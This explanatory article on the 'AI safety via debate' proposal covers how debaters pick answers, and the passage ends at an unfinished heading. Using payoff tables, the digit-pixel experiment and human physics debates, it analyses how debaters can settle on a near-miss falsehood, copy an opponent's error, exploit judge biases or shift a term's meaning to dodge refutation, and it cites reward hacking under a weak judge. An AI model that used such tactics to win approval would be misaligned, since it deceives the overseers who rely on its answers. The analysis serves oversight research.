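# How Debaters Choose Their Answers in the Zero-Sum Debate Game

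## The debate game and the choice of an answer

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then argue before a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI system. The judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei developed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Choosing an answer is itself a move in the game. A debater can say what it believes to be true, copy its opponent, or pick something different, and which option works best depends on the rules.

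### Why a judge might need a debate

For some tasks, a person can show an AI system what to do, for example by labelling images. For others, the person can't perform the task but can recognise a good performance; Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot doing a backflip. Debate is for tasks where people can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and then someone has to point that out, and so on until the judge has heard enough to decide. In OpenAI's companion post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than the witnesses but may be able to tell which one has the better argument.

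Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. A judge cannot count the primes below a million by hand. In the debate Irving and colleagues describe, the first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the second debater names that half. The first debater then splits that half in two, and the process repeats until, after about twenty splits, the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can test. The judge only has to add, subtract and check one number, and a first debater who lied about the total loses.

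The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". That is true of the prime-counting debate by construction. For human judges and ordinary questions it has to be tested, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement to defend and another copy a false one, on subjects that few lay people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges started out with a mistaken belief. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas hearing a single AI adviser argue for one of the statements did not help. Weaker AI models generally benefited less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9%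 to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, and most settings showed no gain comparable to the human one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that AI judges benefit from debate when the system criticising the answer is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of merely summarising it. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and both conditions held in those three. With only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis.

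### The five steps

Carro and colleagues told each debater which statement to defend. The original game leaves that to the debaters. Irving and colleagues define its simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
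5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The paper's example of an instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because the judge chooses between debaters rather than answers, two debaters who give the same answer can still compete over who supports it better, and one of them will win. Irving and colleagues count this freedom to agree as an advantage over a courtroom or a debating club. If the rules forced the debaters onto opposite sides, one of them would usually have to fool the judge to earn its reward, so training would teach it to deceive.

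Step 2 leaves open whether the debaters answer at the same time or one after the other. In the paper's example about where to go on vacation, the second debater hears the first answer before giving its own, and in an experiment with images, one debater has to lie. A statement about the debate game can therefore be true of one version and false of another, so it helps to check which version is meant.

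The debaters choose their answers in the answering stage (steps 1 and 2), then argue about them in the argument stage (steps 3 and 4), when the answers can no longer change. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) separates the two stages because this makes the game much easier to analyse. A debater who can foresee how well each answer would fare against every other answer can choose without considering individual arguments, because it can treat the whole argument stage for each pair of answers as a single number.

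The answering stage can settle the result without a debate. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a group of AI agents who all know the truth and commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, no debate takes place and the person has to accept their answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support, and the agents slightly prefer the person to get it wrong. Sornwanee proves that an even number of agents will then all give the true answer, while an odd number will all give the false one. This is because the agents want to be on the winning side, which is the side with more members. The true answer wins an equal split, but only an even number of agents can split equally. With an odd number, the agents' slight preference for error decides the answer.

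### Payoffs, equilibrium and self-play

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero. Some designs use a different scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask an AI judge for eight independent verdicts. The first debater's payoff is *r*, the share of verdicts in its favor, and the second debater's is 1 − *r*. These payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but the best choices are the same, because doubling each payoff and subtracting one converts it to the scale from −1 to +1.

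A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a particular choice by the opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy may involve chance, such as giving one answer 70% of the time and a different answer 30% of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. If one player must commit to a strategy first and the other then plays a best reply, the first player's best strategy leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

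None of these definitions mentions truth. Two debaters who tell the same lie are in equilibrium if neither could do better with that judge by saying something else. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of their game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they base this hope on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

To get near an equilibrium, "AI Safety via Debate" proposes self-play, the method that produced the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which one neural network plays both sides. The system that Kenton and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind works this way. One language model gets one prompt to solve a mathematics problem and another to criticise the solution. Every batch of training data contains attempts in both roles, and both update the same weights. The two roles are rewarded separately, though. The critic earns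 reward only when the judge sides against the solution, so training pulls the roles in opposite directions.

Self-play keeps the debaters about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent cannot refute. It does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. A network also cannot choose a new strategy for each question, since the same weights produce all of its answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore apply the term "equilibrium" to a debater's behaviour across all debates, and they expect training to reach it only approximately, with some fraction of answers still wrong.

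### Three answers and their margins

Suppose the question is which line of a long computer program makes it crash, and the judge is not a programmer. The true answer, T, is the line that contains the mistake. The program stops at a different line, N, which receives a bad value from T. N is a near miss, a wrong answer that is hard to tell from the true one. A third answer, F, is a line that the program never reaches, so it is clearly wrong.

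In this invented example, T wins 60% of debates against N when both debaters argue as well as they can. The margin of an answer is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, so T has a margin over N of 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.2. A margin of +1 means that an answer always wins, and 0 means an even contest. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, T's margin is also the average payoff of the debater who defends it. Against F, T wins 90% of debates, for a margin of +0.8, and N wins 70%, for a margin of +0.4.

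| Answer defended | Against T | Against N | Against F |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (true) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| N (near miss) | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| F (clearly wrong) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

Each number below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above it, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. The diagonal entries, where both debaters defend the same answer, are zero because the debaters are equally able and a coin toss decides who speaks first. These entries are the most open to change, because a designer can replace them with a tie rule that sets what each debater gets when the answers match.

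T is unbeaten, meaning no other answer has a positive margin against it. If the opponent says N, the best reply is T, which earns 0.2 on average. Two debaters who both say N are not in equilibrium, since either could gain by switching to T.

With a judge who never makes mistakes, as in the prime-counting debate, the true answer would have a margin of +1 over every other answer. The smaller margins in the table allow for judges who make mistakes, and +0.2 is not unduly pessimistic. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after a debate, a margin of about +0.15. The comparison is loose because those debaters had not been trained to win. Still, a debater who defends a near miss before such a judge can expect to win quite often.

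### The answer in use

The argument stage is mainly for training. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the game can stop at the end of step 2, when the system has stated its answer, without a debate. This saves time and computing power, and it fits the way people use AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a system in use is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

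The user cares about how often the system answers T. The 60% win rate of T over N matters only because it affects which answers the system learns to give. If both debaters have learned to answer T, the user always gets the truth, even though the judge would pick N in 40% of debates between the two answers. If the first debater has learned to answer T and the second N, the answer the user gets depends on which role the system takes when it answers. Kovařík and Carey avoid this dependence by treating the winner's answer as the output of the debate, but this requires running a debate for every question, and the output is wrong in 40% of debates between T and N.

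During training, a debater can also become more likely to win without becoming more likely to be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore evaluate their method by checking the first debater's final answer against a reference solution that is not used in the reward. When they trained the same model without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

Buhl and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, worry that a system might behave differently once it is in use. They would therefore keep using debates to evaluate every answer after training, and developers would regularly retrain the system on the results. The user may still see only the answer, but the possibility of a debate can affect which answer the system gives.

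Versions of the game differ in who answers and when, what happens if the answers match, and what a debater gains by giving a false answer. Kovařík and Carey have both debaters answer at the same time, while Sornwanee has them answer in turn. In the game of Kenton and colleagues, only the first debater answers, and the second is a critic who only assesses that answer. If the answers match, the debate goes ahead under the 2018 definition, but Sornwanee cancels it and draws lots for the credit. Against an opponent who says T, a debater who falsely says N loses 0.2 on average. Whether saying N is a mistake depends on what the debater would have received for saying T as well.

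## The vacation question, where the second debater answers after hearing the first

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on vacation. The first debater, Alice, answers Alaska. A judge who hears only that answer can't tell whether somewhere better exists. The second debater, Bob, hears Alice's answer and then says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

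The judge's opinion can flip with every statement, so the debate shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure. Bali may look obviously right to a judge who has forgotten about the passport, and Alaska may look right to one who has never heard of the faster passport service. The debaters also leave out most of the subject, including the beaches and the length of the flights, because each picks the one reply it expects to weaken the other's case most.

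*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, follows the debate to its end. Alice has no answer to the point about expedited passports, and Alaska loses. In an alternative version, Alice objects that Bali is too hot. Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January, so Alaska loses again. If the debaters are good at foreseeing which arguments would win, one such defeat is evidence that Alaska would have lost the other possible debates too. In that case, Alaska has a negative margin against Bali, and Alice's mistake was choosing Alaska as her opening answer.

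### Working backwards from the reply

Bob's answer is both a proposal and an objection to Alaska. Irving and colleagues conclude that a debate in which each side gives only one answer can be enough to find the best destination. Suppose the judge can tell which of any two destinations is better. If Alice names anything but the best one, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best one.

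This is an example of backward induction, which means solving a game by starting from the last move. The argument stage comes last, and for each pair of answers a single margin can stand in for it. Write *m*(*a*, *b*) for the margin of Alice's answer *a* against Bob's answer *b*. One move earlier, Bob knows *a* and picks the *b* that makes *m*(*a*, *b*) as low as possible. Alice foresees this, so she looks up the worst margin of each possible opening and chooses the opening whose worst margin is highest:

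max over *a* of ( min over *b* of *m*(*a*, *b*) )

Because Alice commits to her answer first, her choice and Bob's best reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Her answer loses if Bob can find one reply that beats it, even if it beats a hundred others. Longer sequences of moves and replies, in which one side needs a move that works against every reply, lead to the paper's theorem about PSPACE, a large class of computational problems.

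Kovařík and Carey list this order of play, in which one debater sees the other's answer before choosing, as an extension of their model. They also propose rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This is useful for examining the vacation argument because backward induction alone finds only the answer that is hardest to beat. Showing that this answer is also true requires several further assumptions.

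### What has to hold for the best answer to win

Alice has a safe opening only if there is an answer that no reply beats. But a judge might prefer Bali to Alaska because it is warmer, Hawaii to Bali because it requires no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii because it is cheaper. Bob then has a winning reply to whatever Alice says. If the preferred answer in each pair wins 60% of debates, every opening has a worst margin of −0.2, and Alice might as well choose at random.

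AI judges sometimes have preferences like this. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined how a language model judged three other models' outputs on the same instruction, comparing two at a time. Some verdicts did not fit any single ranking, both when the three models were about equally good and when they were far apart. According to *ELSPR* (2025), the problem is significant even for GPT-4, and rewording the judge's instructions in six ways helped only a little. These judges are several generations old, and they compared finished texts without hearing a debate, so it is hard to say how common such cycles would be in the debate game.

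Irving and colleagues consider a milder difficulty, in which two destinations are too different to compare. Alice could answer that Alaska and Bali can't be compared. To beat that answer, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. Admitting ignorance can thus be the unbeaten answer, and sometimes it should be. But if the judge accepts it too easily, it beats every other answer on every question, and debate becomes useless.

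The unbeaten answer also has to be the true one. This is almost guaranteed with vacations, because the best destination depends largely on what the judge would prefer once the relevant facts are known. But the location of a mistake in a program does not depend on anyone's preferences. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that the first debater will defend whichever position is most likely to win. If complicated positions are harder to defend whether or not they are true, the true answer will probably lose on some questions.

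Bob must be able to find the better answer when there is one. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagines a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The other debater should point to that swan, but if they can't find it, the false claim stands. The same thing happens if Alice opens with a second-rate destination and Bob has never heard of the best one.

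Even a debater who knows the better answer may be unable to defend it. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that the distances were equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure this argument had a flaw but could not find it. The team worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw this way. If a false answer can always get a draw against the true one, Alice loses nothing by opening with the false answer.

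Finally, neither debater may change its answer later. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice responding to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should then win, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. If Alice could switch without penalty, she could open with anything and wait to hear Bob's idea, so the system would never learn to give its best answer first. When Alice loses with Alaska, training makes that opening less likely, and a later version of the system may open with Hawaii.

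### Copying the first answer

So far Bob has always named a different destination, but the 2018 definition also lets him repeat Alice's. Irving and colleagues allow this partly because they don't want to train systems to deceive. In a section headed "No one is forced to lie", they give another reason, that nobody knows in advance exactly what fooling the judge would mean.

This freedom lets Bob repeat Alice's answer if she opens with the best destination. Suppose the rules then split the reward evenly, so that each debater gets zero on the scale from −1 to +1. Bob can always get at least zero by copying, so Alice can never expect more than zero. She gets exactly zero if no answer beats her opening, and less otherwise. Opening with the best answer therefore gets her a draw, although she wins in the paper's vacation argument.

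The sizes of these payoffs come from the crash example in the previous section, which has a true answer T, a near miss N and a clearly wrong answer F.

| First debater opens with | Payoff if the reply is T | Payoff if the reply is N | Payoff if the reply is F | Best reply | First debater's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 | T | 0 |
| N | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | T | −0.2 |
| F | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | T | −0.8 |

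All the payoffs in the table are the first debater's, so the second debater looks for the lowest number in each row. That number is always in the column for T. The second debater should copy a true answer and correct a false one, and it doesn't even need to listen to the opening to do so. The first debater should open with T, which wins half the time, compared with 40% for N and 10% for F. (If the rules made the second debater differ, its least bad reply to T would be N, and the first debater would earn +0.2.)

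With these numbers, both debaters tell the truth. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts this outcome in a side note, which says that strong debaters will often tie if the truth wins, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement loses.

Barnes and Christiano's team told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and therefore to accept anything both debaters agreed on. Under this rule, a judge would accept N if both debaters gave it as their answer, but the team argues that this doesn't affect the best way to play. As long as the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, either debater could do better by switching to the truth. The table meets this condition, since T wins 60% of debates against N. A debater still has to try T against N during training to discover that switching helps.

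### When the near miss is easier to defend

Now suppose the judge finds N more convincing, perhaps because the error message names line N and the explanation of how a bad value got there from line T is hard to follow. N now wins 60% of debates against T, and everything else stays the same.

| First debater opens with | Payoff if the reply is T | Payoff if the reply is N | Payoff if the reply is F | Best reply | First debater's result |
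|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | −0.2 | +0.8 | N | −0.2 |
| N | +0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | N | 0 |
| F | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | T | −0.8 |

Once the judge prefers T in only 40% of debates between T and N, down from 60%, the first debater opens with N and the second copies it. Both know that T is true, but neither has any reason to mention it. Since they never argue T against N, the user always gets N, whereas before the user always got T.

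Sornwanee proves a result of the same form for two agents who answer in turn and choose between two answers, where the true one is slightly harder to support. If the first agent tells the truth, the second can give the false answer and win outright, which is better than agreeing and getting half the credit. The first agent foresees this and gives the false answer, and the second copies it. Both agents slightly prefer the person to be right, but that preference is too weak to make up for losing.

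*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that improves on judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the errors of judges below it. The paper offers this only as an intuition, but in the two-way contest between T and N, the threshold is a margin of zero. Adding judges does not move the threshold, because voting increases the size of the margin without changing its sign. If three judges make independent errors and vote, a 60% chance of choosing T rises to 64.8%, but a 40% chance falls to 35.2%.

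The sign can also differ between questions, which an average conceals. Judges who chose the truth 70% of the time on seven of ten questions, and 30% of the time on the other three, would average 58%, about the same as the human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. Debaters who played perfectly before these hypothetical judges would tell the truth on the seven questions and agree on a falsehood on the other three.

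### Two debaters with the same answer

An even split is only one way to handle matching answers. In the 2018 game, the debate goes ahead and the judge looks for "the most useful true thing". Two debaters who both say T can differ a lot in what else they say. One might trace the bad value through the program step by step, while the other only repeats the line number.

If the debaters are equally able and neither gains from its place in the order, each wins half of these debates, and the first table does not change. But when they compete on argument, the one with the clearer explanation wins, so training makes the system better at explaining. An even split would give both debaters zero whatever they say about T, leaving training nothing to reward. A user who sees only the answer will not notice any improvement, but better arguments for T could also help T win more often against N.

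Irving and colleagues say that behaviour near equilibrium will depend on how much the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of a flaw. They want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points, even if the others are sound, and they suggest that judges punish misleading statements even when this leaves the original question unanswered. If both debaters agree on T, these rules would favour caution, since every extra claim gives the opponent something to attack. A judge who mainly valued new information would encourage them to say more, including things they are less sure of.

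When both debaters have said N, the debate rewards whoever argues better for a false answer. Neither can attack N without damaging its own position, and neither may switch to T, so the fact that N is false never comes up. The only protection is for the second debater to answer T in the first place, and competition on argument can weaken its incentive to do that.

Suppose the second debater wins 65% of debates in which the answers match, because it hears the first debater's explanation and can improve on it. Copying is then worth +0.3 to the second debater. Correcting N to T is worth only +0.2, so it copies the error. The first debater loses 0.3 whether it opens with T or N, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. This depends on the second debater's advantage being larger when the answers match than when they differ, which is plausible because debaters who agree differ less in substance.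 Irving and colleagues expect any advantage from the order of play to be easy to measure. They suggest holding two debates, with the roles swapped in the second, or compensating the weaker position as in Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points.

### Biased judges and imperfect players

Irving and colleagues raise the possibility that Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob may have a sound argument against it, but the judge may reject premises that both debaters accept. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A popular misconception is an attractive opening for a debater who reasons backwards from the judge's verdict. When Irving and colleagues announced the proposal, they listed judges who believe what they want to believe among its fundamental limitations.

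Debate might reduce such a bias or exploit it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving describes an experiment in which employers replied more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical résumés with black-sounding names. A debater could warn the judge to ignore the name, and many judges would probably accept the correction. Another debater could use the name to make the judge uneasy without mentioning race. Irving would count debate as a failure if the second tactic won. The 2018 paper suggests choosing better judges, training them, and telling them to consider what is known instead of what they believe, among other remedies. It also warns that skilled debaters would themselves try to influence the judge's bias. Their efforts would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to inflame.

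Another of the paper's doubts would remain even with a good judge, because the backward induction describes perfect play, which no trained system will achieve. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who come close to perfect play will be honest and only overlook some arguments, but they admit this is "far from a solid argument".

The first table shows why near misses are a particular problem. A first debater who always opens with F loses 90% of the time, so training should soon stop this. One who always opens with N against a perfect opponent still wins 40% of the time, compared with 50% for T. If training stops when neither debater could gain more than 0.2 by changing its strategy, the first debater may still be giving the wrong answer to every question of this kind. With a closer near miss, one that T beats in only 51% of debates, the first debater would gain just 0.02 by switching to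 the truth. The wrong answers most likely to survive training are therefore those hardest to tell from the true one, which are also those a user is least likely to catch.

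## The digit experiment, where the liar must commit to one wrong answer

In the vacation example, both debaters choose what to defend. The 2018 paper also reports an experiment that removes this choice. Irving and colleagues gave one player the true answer, made the other lie, and counted how often the honest player won.

The debaters argued about which digit appeared in a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Debate is meant for debaters who think better than the judge, but the language models of 2018 were too weak for that, so the experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge. Both debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only a few pixels.

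The players took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen ink pixels. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. The researchers kept the judge fixed during the debates because training it alongside the players would have meant giving it the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them.

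### Two rules for the liar

Under the commitment rule, the liar names one wrong digit before the judge sees any pixels. At the end, the judge compares only the liar's digit and the honest debater's, and the debater whose digit it finds more likely wins. Without commitment, the judge picks among all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the picture shows a 5, but the liar claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. That is enough if the liar is committed to 6. An uncommitted liar can switch to another digit, such as 9, so the honest player needs one sequence of pixels that rules out all nine wrong digits. With commitment, the honest player can use a different sequence against each lie. Commitment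 therefore can't hurt the honest player if both sides play perfectly, because a defence that works against every lie also works against the one the liar commits to.

The players were search programs that needed no training. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations, spends more time on the promising ones, and then makes the move it has examined most often. The programs tried 10,000 continuations for each move and could query the judge freely. To find the best lie for a picture, the researchers ran nine games, one for each wrong digit, and counted the picture as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them.

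This way of counting favours the liar because the search sometimes makes mistakes. If all nine lies should lose but each had a 1% chance of winning through a search error, at least one would win on about 8.6% of pictures. The researchers reduced this noise by playing each lie three times with different random choices and averaging the results. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate under commitment was 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels, and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four. Some of the liar's remaining wins may be due to search errors.

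### How often the truth won

| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues summarise the six-pixel result as an improvement in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the judge chooses among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. The games without commitment allow a closer comparison with random pixels because the judge still chooses among ten digits. In those games, replacing random pixels with pixels chosen by the two players raises accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four. Commitment adds another 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four.

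With only four pixels, most of the improvement comes from making the liar stick to one answer. This requirement has the same purpose as the rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the vacation debate. According to the researchers, a lie announced in advance leaves fewer arguments to refute, so a short debate can cover them.

Commitment also makes the order of play less important. Moving second helps because the second player sees the opponent's latest pixel and has the last move. Without commitment, moving second raises the honest player's win rate by 17.4 percentage points in the four-pixel game and 14.1 in the six-pixel game. With commitment, the difference is about 3 points in both. Kovařík and Carey analyse a simplified debate, modelled on the digit game, in which each argument reveals one feature of the world. When the last argument can greatly change the judge's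 final belief, the debaters' best answers can be far from the truth. They suggest treating a large effect of order as a warning sign that a debate is probably not tracking the truth, and the digit results fit this.

### Why 8 and 9 made good lies

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread over many digits, but the liar succeeded mostly with 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players can show only pixels with ink. The best evidence against an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 has ink, but the honest player cannot show empty spots. It is harder to pass off a 5 as a 6, because the honest player can show ink where a 6 has none.

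The honest player in these games knows the right answer and what would prove it, but the rules don't let it present the proof. Letting players reveal background pixels might help, though a better search program would not. Other debates may have the same problem whenever the best evidence is that something is missing.

### If both players could choose

The researchers fixed the roles because honesty is the best strategy if an honest player beats every possible liar. In the earlier table of margins for the program crash, a test with assigned roles would fill in only the row for the true answer, T. If every margin in that row is positive, two debaters who are free to choose will both say T, whatever the other rows contain.

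In the six-pixel game with commitment, the true digit beat all nine wrong digits on about 89% of pictures. On the other 11%, at least one wrong digit beat it, so a debater that expected its opponent to tell the truth would do better to name that wrong digit, even if it were free to tell the truth.

The 11% is an average over the two orders of play. The liar won on 12.6% of pictures when it moved second and on 9.6% when it moved first. If a coin toss decides the order, a lie that wins only when it moves second has a margin of zero, because the truth also wins when it moves second. The share of pictures on which lying is the better choice is therefore closer to 9.6%.

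On those pictures, the experiment doesn't show which answer debaters would choose if both were free to pick, because the researchers played only nine of the 45 possible pairs of digits, the ones that include the true digit. Suppose the picture shows a 5, but a debater claiming 8 beats one claiming 5. If 8 also beats every other digit, both debaters will say 8. But if 3 beats 8, 5 beats 3, and each of these three beats the other seven digits, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose among the three at random with equal probability, and the system will give the right answer a third of the time.

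A later version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, let the first debater choose its digit. Each picture was divided into 36 squares, and the judge saw four of them. The second debater only tried to make the judge doubt the first one's answer. With perfect play against a fixed judge, the first debater chose the true digit on 95.3% of pictures. An adviser with no opponent, who picked both the digit and the squares, chose the true digit on 90.4%.

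The opponent therefore made the choice more honest, but a simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers averaged the judge's output over every possible set of four squares, the highest-scoring digit was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a single random set. The true digit scores well on most sets of squares, so a debater who must choose before the evidence appears has reason to tell the truth even without a skilled opponent. This may also explain part of the gain from commitment in 2018. When the researchers trained the judge on the debates themselves, the advantage over a single adviser largely disappeared.

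*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also tested a rule under which the second debater hears the first debater's digit before naming one, and may name the same digit. The two often agreed, and then neither had a reason to show anything useful, as with an even split of the reward. A judge that saw only the squares was right about 58% of the time, even though the first debater's digit was right 88% to 94% of the time. A judge that also saw the named digits avoided this problem, mostly by learning to accept the first debater's answer. The 2018 experiment could not have shown this effect because its players never agreed.

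### Cats, dogs and human liars

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and one must lie about which it is. They can say anything to the judge, but each may reveal only one pixel. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob must then explain that too. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

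Each excuse Bob makes here restricts what he can say next, so he is committed to more than the word "dog". Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate. They say a debater can lose by contradicting its answer, contradicting something it said earlier, or making a claim specific enough for the judge to check. This should favour the truth, since a true description of the picture is already consistent.

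The honest player usually won these informal games. But people can be bad liars, because they lack practice or dislike lying, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an honest win may then mean little. For example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to list as many details of the picture as possible. This would be easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar, but an AI system might invent details as quickly as the honest player lists real ones. The digit experiment avoids this problem by using the same search program for both players and trying every lie.

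Human liars can also succeed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate where judges could ask questions, every judge identified the liar.

### The physics debates of 2019

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues studied human debates more systematically at OpenAI. Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and was always honest, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within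 ten minutes.

Early debates in which the debaters wrote freely were unreliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater had committed to an answer but not to an argument for it. When asked an awkward question, they would pretend not to understand it or reply with a question of their own.

Under stricter rules, dishonest debaters had another way to escape refutation, which was to shift the meaning of a term. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The claim about displacement was true under only one of these meanings, and the conclusion that the water spills required the other. The debater switched between them depending on which step the opponent attacked.

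The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step would be challenged. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion about spilling. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. So the liar has to decide the whole argument in advance, much as the liar in the digit game has to commit to one digit.

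Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team replayed the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer seemed to depend on what had happened later in the debate. This required both players to act in good faith. Cross-examination looked promising in several examples, but the team was still finding failures easily, and 90% was still a target.

The rules told judges that "exactly one of the players" was trying to be helpful and make true claims. This is true when roles are assigned, and it makes judging easier, because a judge who catches one debater lying knows that the other is honest. If debaters can choose their answers and both tell the truth, the instruction becomes false, and the judge may look for a liar when both are honest. The team's looser instruction, that at least one debater is honest, would still be true.

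Untrained AI systems might both lie in a debate, so that the judge hears two false accounts. Barnes and colleagues worried that honesty could then be hard to learn. If the judge reliably favors a debater only when it is completely honest, a debater gets no credit for lying a little less, so training may never lead it from many lies to none.

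## Both debaters answer at the same time

A debater who answers second, like Bob in the vacation example, knows which answer it has to beat. Kovařík and Carey analyse a game in which neither debater has this advantage. Both debaters know the question and all the relevant facts, each picks an answer without seeing the other's, and then they take turns arguing. The judge can check one claim before setting the payoffs. The winner's answer becomes the output, and if the payoffs are equal, a coin toss decides between the two answers. Irving and colleagues had suggested simultaneous statements to treat the debaters equally, but warned that such a game might be noisier or harder to learn.

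### The answering stage as a matrix

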